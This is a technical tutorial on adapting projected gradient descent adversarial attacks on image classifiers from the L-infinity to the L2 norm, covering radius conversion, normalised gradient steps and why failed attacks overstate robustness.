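# Adapting projected gradient descent attacks from the L-infinity norm to the L2 norm, and why they can miss the worst case

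## What an L2 attack searches for, and why it bounds robustness from one side only

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a label. Many classifiers that do well on ordinary test images go wrong on adversarial examples, which are images that somebody has deliberately altered very slightly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for these images. It nudges the pixels in a direction that raises the classifier's error, pulls them back if they have moved too far from the original, and repeats. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes PGD as the most popular test of a classifier's robustness.

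"Too far" needs a measure of distance. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) popularised PGD with a limit on the change to each pixel, known as an L-infinity limit. People who want to limit the total length of the change instead, measured by the L2 norm, usually adapt the same attack. This requires changes to several parts of the method, and even a correct adaptation can be a much weaker attack than it looks.

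### The classifier and the threat model

A greyscale picture of a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, is 28 pixels wide and 28 high. Each pixel is a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so the picture is a vector x of 784 numbers. The classifier computes ten scores from x, one per digit, and outputs the digit with the highest score. We assume it correctly outputs 7 for this picture.

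The classifier's answer alone gives an attacker little guidance, because it stays at "7" until it jumps to another digit. So the attacker uses a loss, a number that rises smoothly as the classifier does worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which converts the ten scores into probabilities and takes minus the natural logarithm of the correct digit's probability. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and about 2.3 when it is 0.10.

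Now add a perturbation δ, another vector of 784 numbers. The threat model is the set of perturbations open to the attacker, and it has two conditions:

- the size of δ, in the chosen norm, is at most the radius ε;
- every pixel of x + δ stays in the pixel range, between 0 and 1.

An adversarial example is an image x + δ that meets both conditions and whose highest score is for a digit other than 7. The definition relies on ε being small enough that a person would still see a 7, but a norm is only a crude measure of how different two images look to people.

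The two norms are

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₇₈₄²)

Under an L-infinity radius of 0.3, every pixel may move by up to 0.3 and no pixel's movement costs any other pixel anything. Under an L2 radius, all the pixels draw on one budget. With a radius of 2 the squared changes may add up to 4, and there are many ways to spend that:

| Pixels changed | Change to each | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
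|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.071 | 2 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The top row changes every pixel slightly, while the bottom row turns four black pixels fully white. An attacker with an L-infinity radius of 0.3 can make the changes in the first two rows but not those in the last two. An L2 attacker can make any of them, or a mixture, so it has to work out how to distribute its budget across the pixels.

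### The attacker's problem in two forms

A fixed-budget attack takes the radius as given and pushes the loss as high as it can:

maximise loss(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1

A minimum-norm attack takes the wrong answer as given and looks for the cheapest way to get it:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to a changed decision and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats the fixed-budget and minimum-norm problems as two ways of handling a trade-off between how thoroughly the perturbation fools the classifier and how large it is. The exact answer to the minimum-norm problem, d\*, is the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. An adversarial example exists at radius ε exactly when d\* is at most ε, so knowing d\* is enough to tell whether the classifier can be fooled at any given radius. If d\* for the handwritten 7 is 1.4, the classifier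 can be fooled at radius 2 but not at radius 1. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each radius, although running it at a series of shrinking radii gives an estimate of d\*.

In the fixed-budget form, maximising cross-entropy does not always produce a wrong answer, even when one is available. If the correct digit has probability 0.11 and each of the other nine has slightly less, the loss is about 2.2 but the classifier is still right. At another point, the correct digit might have probability 0.45 and a single rival 0.55, which makes the classifier wrong with a loss of only 0.8. Even a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy could choose the first point and miss the second. A loss that subtracts the correct digit's score from the highest rival score avoids this problem, because it is positive exactly when a rival scores higher than the correct digit.

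The strongest attack finds an adversarial example whenever the threat model contains one. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, call such an attack exact and every other attack heuristic, so PGD is heuristic by their definition.

### Why the strongest adversary is out of reach

A neural network's loss is not concave in the pixels, so walking uphill may not lead to the highest loss in the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues found many local maxima spread widely through that set, and each run of a gradient method climbs toward only one of them. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they said that isolated higher maxima might exist. The result is fair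 evidence about gradient attacks in the L-infinity norm. But all 100,000 runs used the same method, so their agreement can't rule out a point with higher loss that the method is bad at finding.

For networks made of ReLUs, an attacker can solve the problem exactly instead of hill-climbing. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Within a region of inputs where each ReLU stays either on or off, the network is a linear function plus a constant. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) explain in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* that finding the smallest L2 perturbation within such a region is a convex problem that a solver can handle efficiently. Solving it for every region and keeping the shortest perturbation gives d\*.

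The trouble is the number of regions. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that splitting a network with n ReLUs into its on-off cases can produce 2ⁿ subproblems. The paper's aircraft collision-avoidance networks had 300 ReLUs each, tiny by today's standards, but that allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, subproblems.

Better bookkeeping helps in practice, but probably not in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any exists. Marro and Lombardi extended the result to adversarial attacks in every Lp norm, including L2.

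The proofs encode a logic problem as a network, and Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives an unusually clean version. The problem is a formula of m clauses, each satisfied when at least one of its three true-or-false conditions holds. Soltanalian builds a network with four ReLUs per clause whose highest output, over all inputs between 0 and 1, is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. With 30 clauses, a maximum of 10 means that some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and anything lower means that none does. Anyone who could always maximise such a network quickly could therefore solve the logic problem quickly too. The problem remains hard when a small amount of random noise is added to all the weights, so the hardness doesn't depend on finely tuned weights.

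Guaranteeing even an approximate answer is hard. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Under a standard assumption about how long logic puzzles take to solve, checking the regions one by one is essentially the best general method. For the minimum-norm form, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) gives a similar result in the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a distance within a factor of roughly ln n of the true minimum for a network of n neurons.

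These theorems concern the worst case, and the networks that people actually train may be easier cases. Marro and Lombardi checked this on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers (CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs) with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. They ran a pool of seven heuristic attacks and compared the best distance found with the output of an exact solver. The experiments took around 45,000 core-hours. On average, the pool's best distance exceeded the true minimum by only 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. These are good results for heuristics, but they are for the L-infinity norm and a varied pool of attacks rather than PGD alone. They also leave out the 12% to 16% of cases in which the solver did not reach an optimum, which may well have been the harder ones.

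Exact methods have improved since then, though not enough to make attacks redundant. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem. One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates the difficulty. It uses two deliberately small vision transformers and an L-infinity radius of 1/255. Its proposers removed the images on which PGD, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found an adversarial example, and those that a simple verifier could already prove safe. From the images that neither method had settled, they kept 100 per network.

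### The L-infinity loop

Since the exact problem is too hard, PGD settles for climbing. In the L-infinity version the loop looks like this, where `x` is the original image, `eps` the radius and `alpha` the step size:

```
1  z = x + random noise in [-eps, eps], clipped to [0, 1]
2  repeat for the chosen number of steps:
3      g = gradient of the loss at z, with respect to the pixels
4      z = z + alpha * sign(g)
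5      z = clip(z, x - eps, x + eps)
6      z = clip(z, 0, 1)
7  return z
```

For each of the 784 pixels, line 3 computes whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. Line 4 keeps only the sign of this gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly `alpha`. Line 5 moves any pixel that is more than `eps` from its original value back to that limit, and line 6 keeps pixels within the valid range. For their MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. With those settings, a black background pixel can end up anywhere from 0 to 0.3, and a pixel that started at 0.9 can end up anywhere from 0.6 to 1.

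Four ingredients of this loop belong to the L-infinity norm:

- **The radius.** `eps` is a limit per pixel, so the number 0.3 means something quite different as a total length.
- **The direction.** The sign in line 4 gives the steepest uphill step only when the limit applies to each pixel separately.
- **The projection.** Line 5 can treat the pixels one at a time because the L-infinity limit does.
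- **The step length.** An `alpha` of 0.01 moves each pixel by 0.01, whatever distance that makes for the image as a whole.

The random start in line 1 also depends on the shape of the allowed set. The gradient in line 3 is computed the same way for L2. Line 6 enforces the pixel range, which is the same in both norms, but combining that range with an L2 limit takes some care.

### What a failed attack means

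If the loop ends with a perturbed image that the classifier gets wrong, the classifier is not robust on the original image at this radius. Anyone can check this by running the classifier on the perturbed image and measuring the L2 norm of the perturbation.

Suppose instead that the classifier still outputs "7". The threat model may contain no adversarial example, or it may contain many that the loop missed because it climbed towards the wrong local maximum, took steps of the wrong size or ran out of steps. The output is the same in every case. Marro and Lombardi note that a failed heuristic attack does not guarantee that the model is robust at that input.

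This carries over to robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. Suppose a classifier labels 990 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 240 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 75%. The true robust accuracy, against the strongest adversary, could be anywhere from zero to 75%. If a second attack breaks 100 of the remaining 750 images, the measured figure drops to 65%, and adding more attacks can never raise it. Similarly, a minimum-norm attack finds a perturbation at least as long as the shortest one, so its length is an upper bound on d\*.

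How far measured accuracy falls under attack depends partly on the effort put into the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one MNIST network at an L-infinity radius of 0.3 and measured 95.6% accuracy against a single gradient step, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. The gap can be much larger when the original evaluation was careless or the defence happened to interfere with the attack. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published classifiers with a fixed set of four attacks, and in all but two cases they got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. The higher figures were still valid upper bounds, but they were loose, and readers had taken them for measurements of robust accuracy itself.

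A lower bound on d\* has to come from a certificate, a proof that no adversarial example exists within some radius. If a certificate covers radius 0.5 and an attack succeeds at 1.4, then d\* lies between the two. But Croce and colleagues note that such guarantees are hard to get for larger networks or larger perturbations, so in practice the attack's upper bound is often all there is, and the attack's output doesn't show how loose that bound is. It can be very loose. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained an MNIST classifier to resist L-infinity attacks, then measured its robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 2. It was 78.1% with PGD and 14.0% with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

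## Choosing the L2 radius: how budgets in the two norms compare

The first thing to change in the L-infinity loop is `eps`. The L-infinity norm limits the change to each pixel value, while the L2 norm limits the total length of the change, so how the two limits compare depends on how many numbers make up the image.

### A cube between two balls

Let d be the number of values in the image, and let m be the largest absolute change in a perturbation δ, so that m = ‖δ‖∞. One of the squared changes equals m² and none exceeds it, so all d of them add up to at least m² and at most d·m². Taking square roots gives

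‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

A perturbation's L2 norm equals its L-infinity norm when only one value changes, and rises to √d times the L-infinity norm when all d values change by the same amount.

The perturbations within an L-infinity radius ε form a cube with sides of length 2ε, and those within an L2 radius form a ball. The largest ball that fits inside the cube touches the middle of each face and has radius ε. The smallest ball that contains the cube passes through its corners and has radius √d·ε, where d is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions the outer ball is about 1.41 times as wide as the inner one, and this ratio grows with d.

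For MNIST, √784 is 28, so a perturbation within an L-infinity radius of 0.3 can have an L2 norm of up to 8.4. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. The usual L-infinity radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of image files, which allows an L2 norm of up to 1.74. Researchers often crop ImageNet photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes d 150,528 and √d about 388. An L-infinity radius of 4/255 then allows an L2 norm of up to 6.1, and 8/255 allows up to 12.2.

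Dividing an L2 radius by √d gives the root-mean-square change per value, which is easier to picture. An L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 2.3/255 per value.

### Which guarantees carry over

A classifier with no adversarial example in the L-infinity cube of radius ε is also robust at L2 radius ε, because the L2 ball of that radius lies inside the cube. This doesn't guarantee robustness at any larger L2 radius. For example, a classifier that depends on a single pixel, and changes its answer when that pixel moves by slightly more than ε, is fully robust at L-infinity radius ε but fails at an L2 radius barely above ε. On CIFAR-10, perfect L-infinity robustness at 8/255 guarantees L2 robustness only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the customary radius of 0.5. In the other direction, L2 robustness at 0.5 guarantees L-infinity robustness at 0.5/√d, or 2.3/255.

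A classifier could resist perturbations longer than the longest one in the cube, so that length is not an upper limit on its L2 robustness. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, used this length to derive "upper limits" of 8.4 on MNIST and 443/255 on CIFAR-10 for the networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity attacks. By matching accuracy levels on published plots, they found that the networks reached roughly 10% of those limits. On MNIST, robustness throughout the cube guarantees L2 robustness only up to 1/28 of 8.4, or 3.6%.

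A certificate for the cube can also be almost useless for the ball in practice. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019), certifying the L-infinity cube was not enough, even though the L2 adversarial examples found for an ordinary MNIST network all lay inside it. For networks trained to be provably robust in L-infinity, the upper bound on the L2 error was above 99%. Attacks found adversarial examples for comparatively few images, so the true L2 error could have been almost anywhere between the error found by attacks and that bound.

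Robustness in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, closes much of the gap between L-infinity and L2 robustness. An L1 limit covers perturbations concentrated in a few values, while an L-infinity limit covers small changes spread over many. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) proves that a linear classifier robust in both norms is also robust at an L2 radius of about √(ε∞·ε₁), where ε∞ and ε₁ are the two radii. The paper also reports fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network on several pairs of radii, each of which gives about 0.62 in this formula. The resulting networks had similar measured L2 robustness, so the formula seems to be a fair guide for deep networks, although the proof does not cover them.

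### Matching the volumes

Another rule picks the ball with the same volume as the cube. The cube's volume is (2ε)^d, and that of a ball of radius r is π^(d/2)·r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. Setting them equal and using Stirling's approximation for the factorial gives, for large d,

r ≈ √(2/(πe)) · √d · ε ≈ 0.48 · √d · ε

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 this is 0.84, and for MNIST at 0.3 it is about 4.1.

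*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proposes this rule in reply to an argument by Ian Goodfellow. Goodfellow had noted that an L2 ball of radius 3.96 on MNIST can contain both a real 3 and a real 7, whereas the cube with ε = 3.96/28 = 0.14 seemed to rule out such a change of class. He concluded that L-infinity was the better norm. The paper replies that he compared the cube with the ball around it, which on MNIST has about 10²⁴⁵ times the cube's volume. With equal volumes, the L-infinity attacker would get a radius of about 0.3 instead of 0.14.

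Volume is still an odd way to compare budgets in so many dimensions. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses a simpler formula, √(d/π)·ε, which the paper calls an overapproximation within a constant factor, and *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) adopts it. The resulting radius is only about 17% larger than the equal-volume radius, but because volume grows with the 784th power of the radius on MNIST, the ball has around 10⁵⁰ times the volume of the cube.

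Matching the volumes also gives the two attackers almost entirely different perturbations. A random point in the CIFAR-10 cube at 8/255 almost always has an L2 norm very close to 1.00, so it lies outside the equal-volume ball, whose radius is 0.84. A random point in that ball typically changes about 120 of the 3,072 values by more than 8/255, so it lies outside the cube.

### Matching by attack success or by eye

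Someone comparing two attacks usually wants radii at which they are about equally damaging, and no formula in ε and d can supply those. A linear classifier makes the reason clear. If w is its vector of weights and s is the amount by which its score must change to alter the decision, the distances to the decision boundary (ignoring the pixel range) are

L-infinity distance = s / ‖w‖₁, L2 distance = s / ‖w‖₂

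The L2 distance is therefore ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the L-infinity distance. That ratio is 1 when only one weight is nonzero and √d when all d weights have the same magnitude. If the L-infinity distance on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, the L2 distance can be anything from 0.031 to 1.74, and it is near 1.39 if the weights are drawn from a normal distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also makes the general point that a model that relies on many weak features is especially exposed to L-infinity perturbations, which can shift all of them at once.

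The radii can instead be chosen by experiment. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran attacks at a range of radii on 100 classes of ImageNet. They wanted a network trained on images attacked at the smallest radius to be about as accurate as an ordinary one. The largest radius had to cut accuracy substantially even after such training, or change the images enough to confuse people. On the 0-to-255 scale they settled on L-infinity radii from 1 to 32 and L2 radii from 150 to 4,800 (0.59 to 18.8 when pixels run from 0 to 1). They also showed that badly chosen ranges can mislead, since two of the other attacks they tested looked stronger when they deliberately kept only the results at mismatched radii.

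This kind of calibration is probably the best basis for comparing norms, but it requires many runs, and the result is specific to the networks and attacks tested.

The L2 radius should also be too small to change which class a person sees in the image. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* gives 3.24 as the smallest L2 distance between any two digits in MNIST. The equal-volume L2 radius for an L-infinity radius of 0.3 is 4.1, which exceeds both that distance and the 3.96 that can turn a 3 into a 7, so it makes little sense to expect a classifier to keep its answer at that radius. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* cautiously treats a perturbation as safe when it is a tenth of the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class. The paper also constructs a toy set of sports ball pictures in which every pair differs by less than 0.11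 in L-infinity, so an L-infinity radius of 0.11 would permit changes of class there that the equal-volume L2 ball excludes.

### Where the customary radii come from

In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) give 0.5 as the standard L2 radius on CIFAR-10, alongside 8/255 for L-infinity. Tramèr and Boneh paired an L2 radius of 2 with an L-infinity radius of 0.3 on MNIST. A common L2 radius on ImageNet is 3.

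| Dataset | L-infinity radius | Ball inside the cube | Equal volume | Ball around the cube | Customary L2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.84 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 4/255 | 0.016 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 3 |

The customary L2 radii appear to be round numbers kept by convention. Those for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are about a quarter of the radius of the smallest L2 ball containing the L-infinity cube, well below the equal-volume radius, while the ImageNet radius of 3 happens to be close to the equal-volume radius for 4/255. These radii let people compare classifiers at a fixed L2 radius, but they don't make L2 accuracy comparable with L-infinity accuracy.

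Research on certificates uses a smaller radius, 36/255, whose origin is easier to trace. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* gives it as the CIFAR-10 equivalent of an L-infinity radius of 2/255. The paper's formula converts 0.1 on MNIST to 1.58, matching the value the paper reports, but it gives 36/255 on CIFAR-10 only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. Counting all 3,072 colour values gives about 62.5/255, so the calculation seems to have left out the three colour channels.

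Recent papers still use the L2 radius of 36/255. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, and *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) reports it at those radii and at 255/255. This does no harm when everyone certifies at the same radius, but an L2 radius of 36/255 is a poor substitute for an L-infinity radius of 2/255.

### Shrinking a finished L-infinity perturbation

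Multiplying the perturbation δ from a finished L-infinity attack by r/‖δ‖₂ shrinks its L2 norm to the radius r. The resulting image stays in the pixel range because it lies on the straight line between the original image and the attacked one, which are both in that range.

Shrinking an L-infinity perturbation to fit the L2 radius usually gives a weak attack. A CIFAR-10 perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has an L2 norm of 1.74, so fitting it into a radius of 0.5 shrinks it to 29% of its size. Every value then moves by 2.3/255. This is an L-infinity attack at a smaller radius, whereas an L2 attacker could move one value by 0.5, or sixteen values by 0.125 each.

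For a linear classifier, the best L2 perturbation is proportional to the weights and changes the score by r·‖w‖₂, while the shrunken perturbation changes it by r·‖w‖₁/√d. If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, the shrunken perturbation changes the score by about 80% as much as the best one. But if 30 of the 3,072 weights are 1 and the rest are 0.001, the best perturbation changes the score by 5.48r and the shrunken one by 0.60r, about a ninth as much. The gap is likely to be larger for classifiers trained against L-infinity attacks, since that training makes them more resistant to evenly spread changes.

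In a deep network, scaling δ down weakens the attack further, because the L-infinity attack optimized δ for its effect at full length, and the network's decision may not change at 29% of that length.

### A small drop at 64/255

Khan and Krawczyk (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, offer a recent example of how a converted budget can mislead. Their system looks for defects in photographs of products after seeing only a few normal examples. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a random defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. With four normal examples and their defence switched on, the results on three datasets were:

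| Dataset | No attack | L2 PGD, radius 64/255 | L-infinity PGD, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.7% | 93.6% | 76.2% |
| VisA | 89.5% | 84.3% | 61.8% |
| MPDD | 76.3% | 73.3% | 59.4% |

Khan and Krawczyk conclude that the L2 attacker is "structurally weaker" at comparable nominal budgets because an L2 limit spreads the perturbation over all pixels, while an L-infinity limit lets each pixel move by the full amount. They sensibly add that the small drop does not indicate special robustness to L2 attacks.

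The two budgets are not comparable, however. The images are 448 by 448 pixels, so d is about 602,000 and √d is 776. A perturbation at L-infinity radius 8/255 can have an L2 norm of up to 24.3, about 97 times the L2 budget of 64/255, or 0.25. An L2 ball with the same volume as the L-infinity ball would have a radius of roughly 11.8. Spread evenly, the L2 budget changes each value by 0.08/255, less than a tenth of one brightness step. Alternatively, it can move just 64 of the 602,000 values by 8/255, while the L-infinity attacker can move all of them by that much. With so small an L2 budget, a loss of three to five points looks more like a sign of fragility than of a weak attacker.

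The explanation about spreading also has the geometry backwards. An L2 limit lets a perturbation spread out but doesn't require it to, and at 64/255 the attacker can move a single value eight times as far as the L-infinity attacker can. The attack itself could have caused the spreading. Khan and Krawczyk describe their PGD as taking steps along the sign of the gradient for any norm, which moves every value by the same amount. If their L2 attack worked that way, it was also a poor L2 attack.

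The ranking can reverse at larger L2 radii. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked object detectors, which locate and label things in photographs, at L-infinity radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and L2 radii of 10, 20 and 30. One detector, EMS-YOLO, lost 59.1%, 81.0% and 92.0% of its accuracy to the L-infinity attacks, and 87.1%, 93.0% and 96.4% to the L2 attacks. Treating those pairs of radii as equivalent would make the L-infinity attack look weaker.

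## Changing the step: from the sign of the gradient to the normalised gradient

Line 4 of the L-infinity loop changes pixels by equal amounts. Under the L2 norm, the pixels share one budget, so a good step makes larger changes to the pixels that affect the loss most. The L2 version therefore steps along the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of along its sign.

### The steepest step in each norm

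Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current image, with one entry per pixel value. A small step v changes the loss by approximately

g·v = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + g_d·v_d

This sum is the first-order gain. The steepest-ascent direction is the step of norm at most 1 with the largest gain, so it depends on which norm measures the step. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) similarly define each PGD step as the change within the allowed set that has the largest inner product with the gradient.

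In the L-infinity norm, each vᵢ can be anything from −1 to 1, regardless of the others. The best choice is the sign of gᵢ, which contributes |gᵢ| to the sum, so the total gain is ‖g‖₁. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) gives the same proof for sign-based methods of training networks.

The dot product g·v equals ‖g‖₂·‖v‖₂·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. With the L2 length of v fixed at 1, the product is largest when v points in the same direction as g, so the step is g/‖g‖₂ and the gain is ‖g‖₂.

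In the L1 norm, the absolute changes can add up to at most 1. Changing value i by one unit gains |gᵢ|, so the best step puts the whole change into the value with the largest |gᵢ| and gains ‖g‖∞.

For a three-pixel image with g = (3, −4, 0), the steps are:

| Norm of the step | Steepest step | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (1, −1, 0) | 7 |
| L2 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 5 |
| L1 | (0, −1, 0) | 4 |

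All three are cases of one formula. For a p-norm with p greater than 1, let q be the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. The steepest step is

vᵢ = sign(gᵢ)·|gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1)

and its gain is ‖g‖_q. With p = 2, q is also 2 and the formula returns the normalised gradient. As p grows, q approaches 1, the exponent approaches 0 and only the signs are left. As p shrinks towards 1, q grows without limit and the largest entry swamps the rest.

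The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) puts the damage an attacker can do, to first order, at ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The paper finds that with the usual random initial weights, the damage from an L-infinity attack grows like ε√d. The L2 length of such a gradient doesn't grow with d, so an L2 attack does comparable damage only if its radius grows like √d. This is also the ratio between the radii of the smallest ball containing the L-infinity cube and the largest ball inside it.

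### What a sign step costs under an L2 budget

The sign vector has an L2 length of √k, where k is the number of nonzero entries in the gradient, as *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) notes in its analysis of training methods. If every entry is nonzero, k is d. Scaling the sign vector to unit L2 length gives a gain of ‖g‖₁/√d, while the best step gains ‖g‖₂. The sign step therefore achieves this share of the best first-order gain:

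efficiency = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

The efficiency is 1 when all entries have the same magnitude and falls towards 1/√d when one entry dominates. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) use the square of this ratio in *signSGD* to measure how dense a vector is.

If the entries of g are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the efficiency is about √(2/π), or 0.80. This is the same figure we found for a shrunken L-infinity perturbation on the linear classifier with normally distributed weights. An evaluator might never notice a loss this small.

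Suppose the gradient g for an MNIST image has 50 entries equal to 1 and the other 734 equal to one millionth. Then ‖g‖₁ is about 50, ‖g‖₂ is about 7.07 and √d is 28, so the efficiency is 50/(28 × 7.07), or about 0.25. With an L2 radius of 2, the sign step changes every pixel by 0.071 and raises the linearised loss by about 3.6. The best step changes the 50 important pixels by 0.28 each, leaves the others almost unchanged and raises the linearised loss by about 14.1. The sign step does worse because 94% of its squared length comes from pixels that hardly affect the loss.

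The tiny entries cause all of this loss. If they were exactly zero, their signs would be zero too, and the sign step would point in the same direction as the L2 step. Computed gradients often contain many tiny but nonzero entries, and the sign function gives each of them the same weight as the largest entry.

A linear classifier illustrates the effect on an evaluation. If its weights are w and the score must change by s to reach the boundary, the true L2 distance from the input to the boundary is s/‖w‖₂ (again ignoring the pixel range), but a perturbation along the sign of the weights needs a length of √d·s/‖w‖₁. The ratio of the first length to the second is again the efficiency, with w in place of g.

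If the weights follow the pattern of the MNIST example and s is 7.07, the true distance to the boundary is 1.0, but the sign direction reaches it only at 3.96. An attack with L2 steps therefore succeeds at a radius of 2, while one with sign steps fails. Suppose the test images lie at true distances spread evenly between 0 and 4. The true robust accuracy at radius 2 is then 50%, but the estimate from the sign attack is 87% because it breaks only the images closer than about 0.5.

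Taking more steps doesn't help. When the loss is linear, each sign step adds the same vector, so after each rescaling to the radius, the perturbation points closer to that vector's direction. Even an attack that started at the best L2 perturbation would drift away from it, and the loss would fall. A deep network's gradient changes from step to step, which makes the drift less predictable, but sign steps still pull the perturbation off course in the same way.

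Sign steps work well for training networks, but this does not count against the argument here, because training puts no L2 ball around the starting weights. An L2 attacker has to fit the final perturbation into the ball, whatever steps produced it. The training results concern gradients with respect to a network's weights. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) finds that sign steps can make faster progress than gradient descent when gradients are dense and the curvature of the loss lines up with the coordinate axes, and Bernstein and colleagues found dense gradients when they trained networks. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) puts the possible speed-up over normalised gradients at a factor of d when the curvature is suitably aligned.

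Training against L-infinity attacks probably makes a sign step less efficient, just as it weakens a shrunken L-infinity perturbation. To first order, this training penalises ε‖g‖₁, and a network can lower that sum by relying on fewer pixels. An L2 evaluation that kept the sign step would then overstate the robustness of L-infinity defences more than that of ordinary networks.

### Why each image needs its own normalisation

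With the sign gone, line 4 of the loop becomes

```
4  z = z + alpha * g / (norm2(g) + 1e-10)
```

where `norm2(g)` is the L2 norm of the gradient for this one image and the small constant prevents division by zero. `alpha` is now the L2 length of the step. Its old value needs changing as well, since moving all 784 pixels by 0.01 makes a step of length 0.28.

In the L-infinity loop, the sign function discards the gradient's length, so it has no effect on the step. The length of a raw gradient step, `z + alpha * g`, is proportional to the gradient's length, which varies widely between images. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the gradient's length is (1 − p) times the length of the gradient of the score difference, where p is the probability of the correct class, so the step gets shorter as the classifier becomes more confident in that class.

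Take a linear classifier whose score difference has a gradient of length 10, and set `alpha` to 0.1:

| Probability of correct class | Distance to boundary | First raw step | Normalised step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.92 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

The raw step overshoots the first image's boundary by a factor of ten. On the second image, 40 raw steps cover a distance of about 0.004, and the attack needs roughly 1,000 raw steps to reach the boundary, whereas ten normalised steps are enough. Both images have adversarial examples within an L2 radius of 1, but a 40-step attack with raw gradients finds one only for the first. The classifier looks robust on the second image only because it was confident in its prediction.

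A larger `alpha` for the whole test set can't fix this, because no single value suits both images. Dividing by one norm computed over a batch, the group of images a program processes together, doesn't help either. The least confident image would account for almost all of that norm, and the second image's step would shrink to 0.000025.

The length of a raw gradient step also depends on the batch size. Programs usually average the loss over the batch, which divides each image's gradient by the number of images, so a raw step is 100 times shorter in a batch of 100 than for an image on its own. Dividing each image's gradient by its own length cancels that factor. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, averages the loss this way but then normalises each image's gradient separately, so the batch size has practically no effect on the step length.

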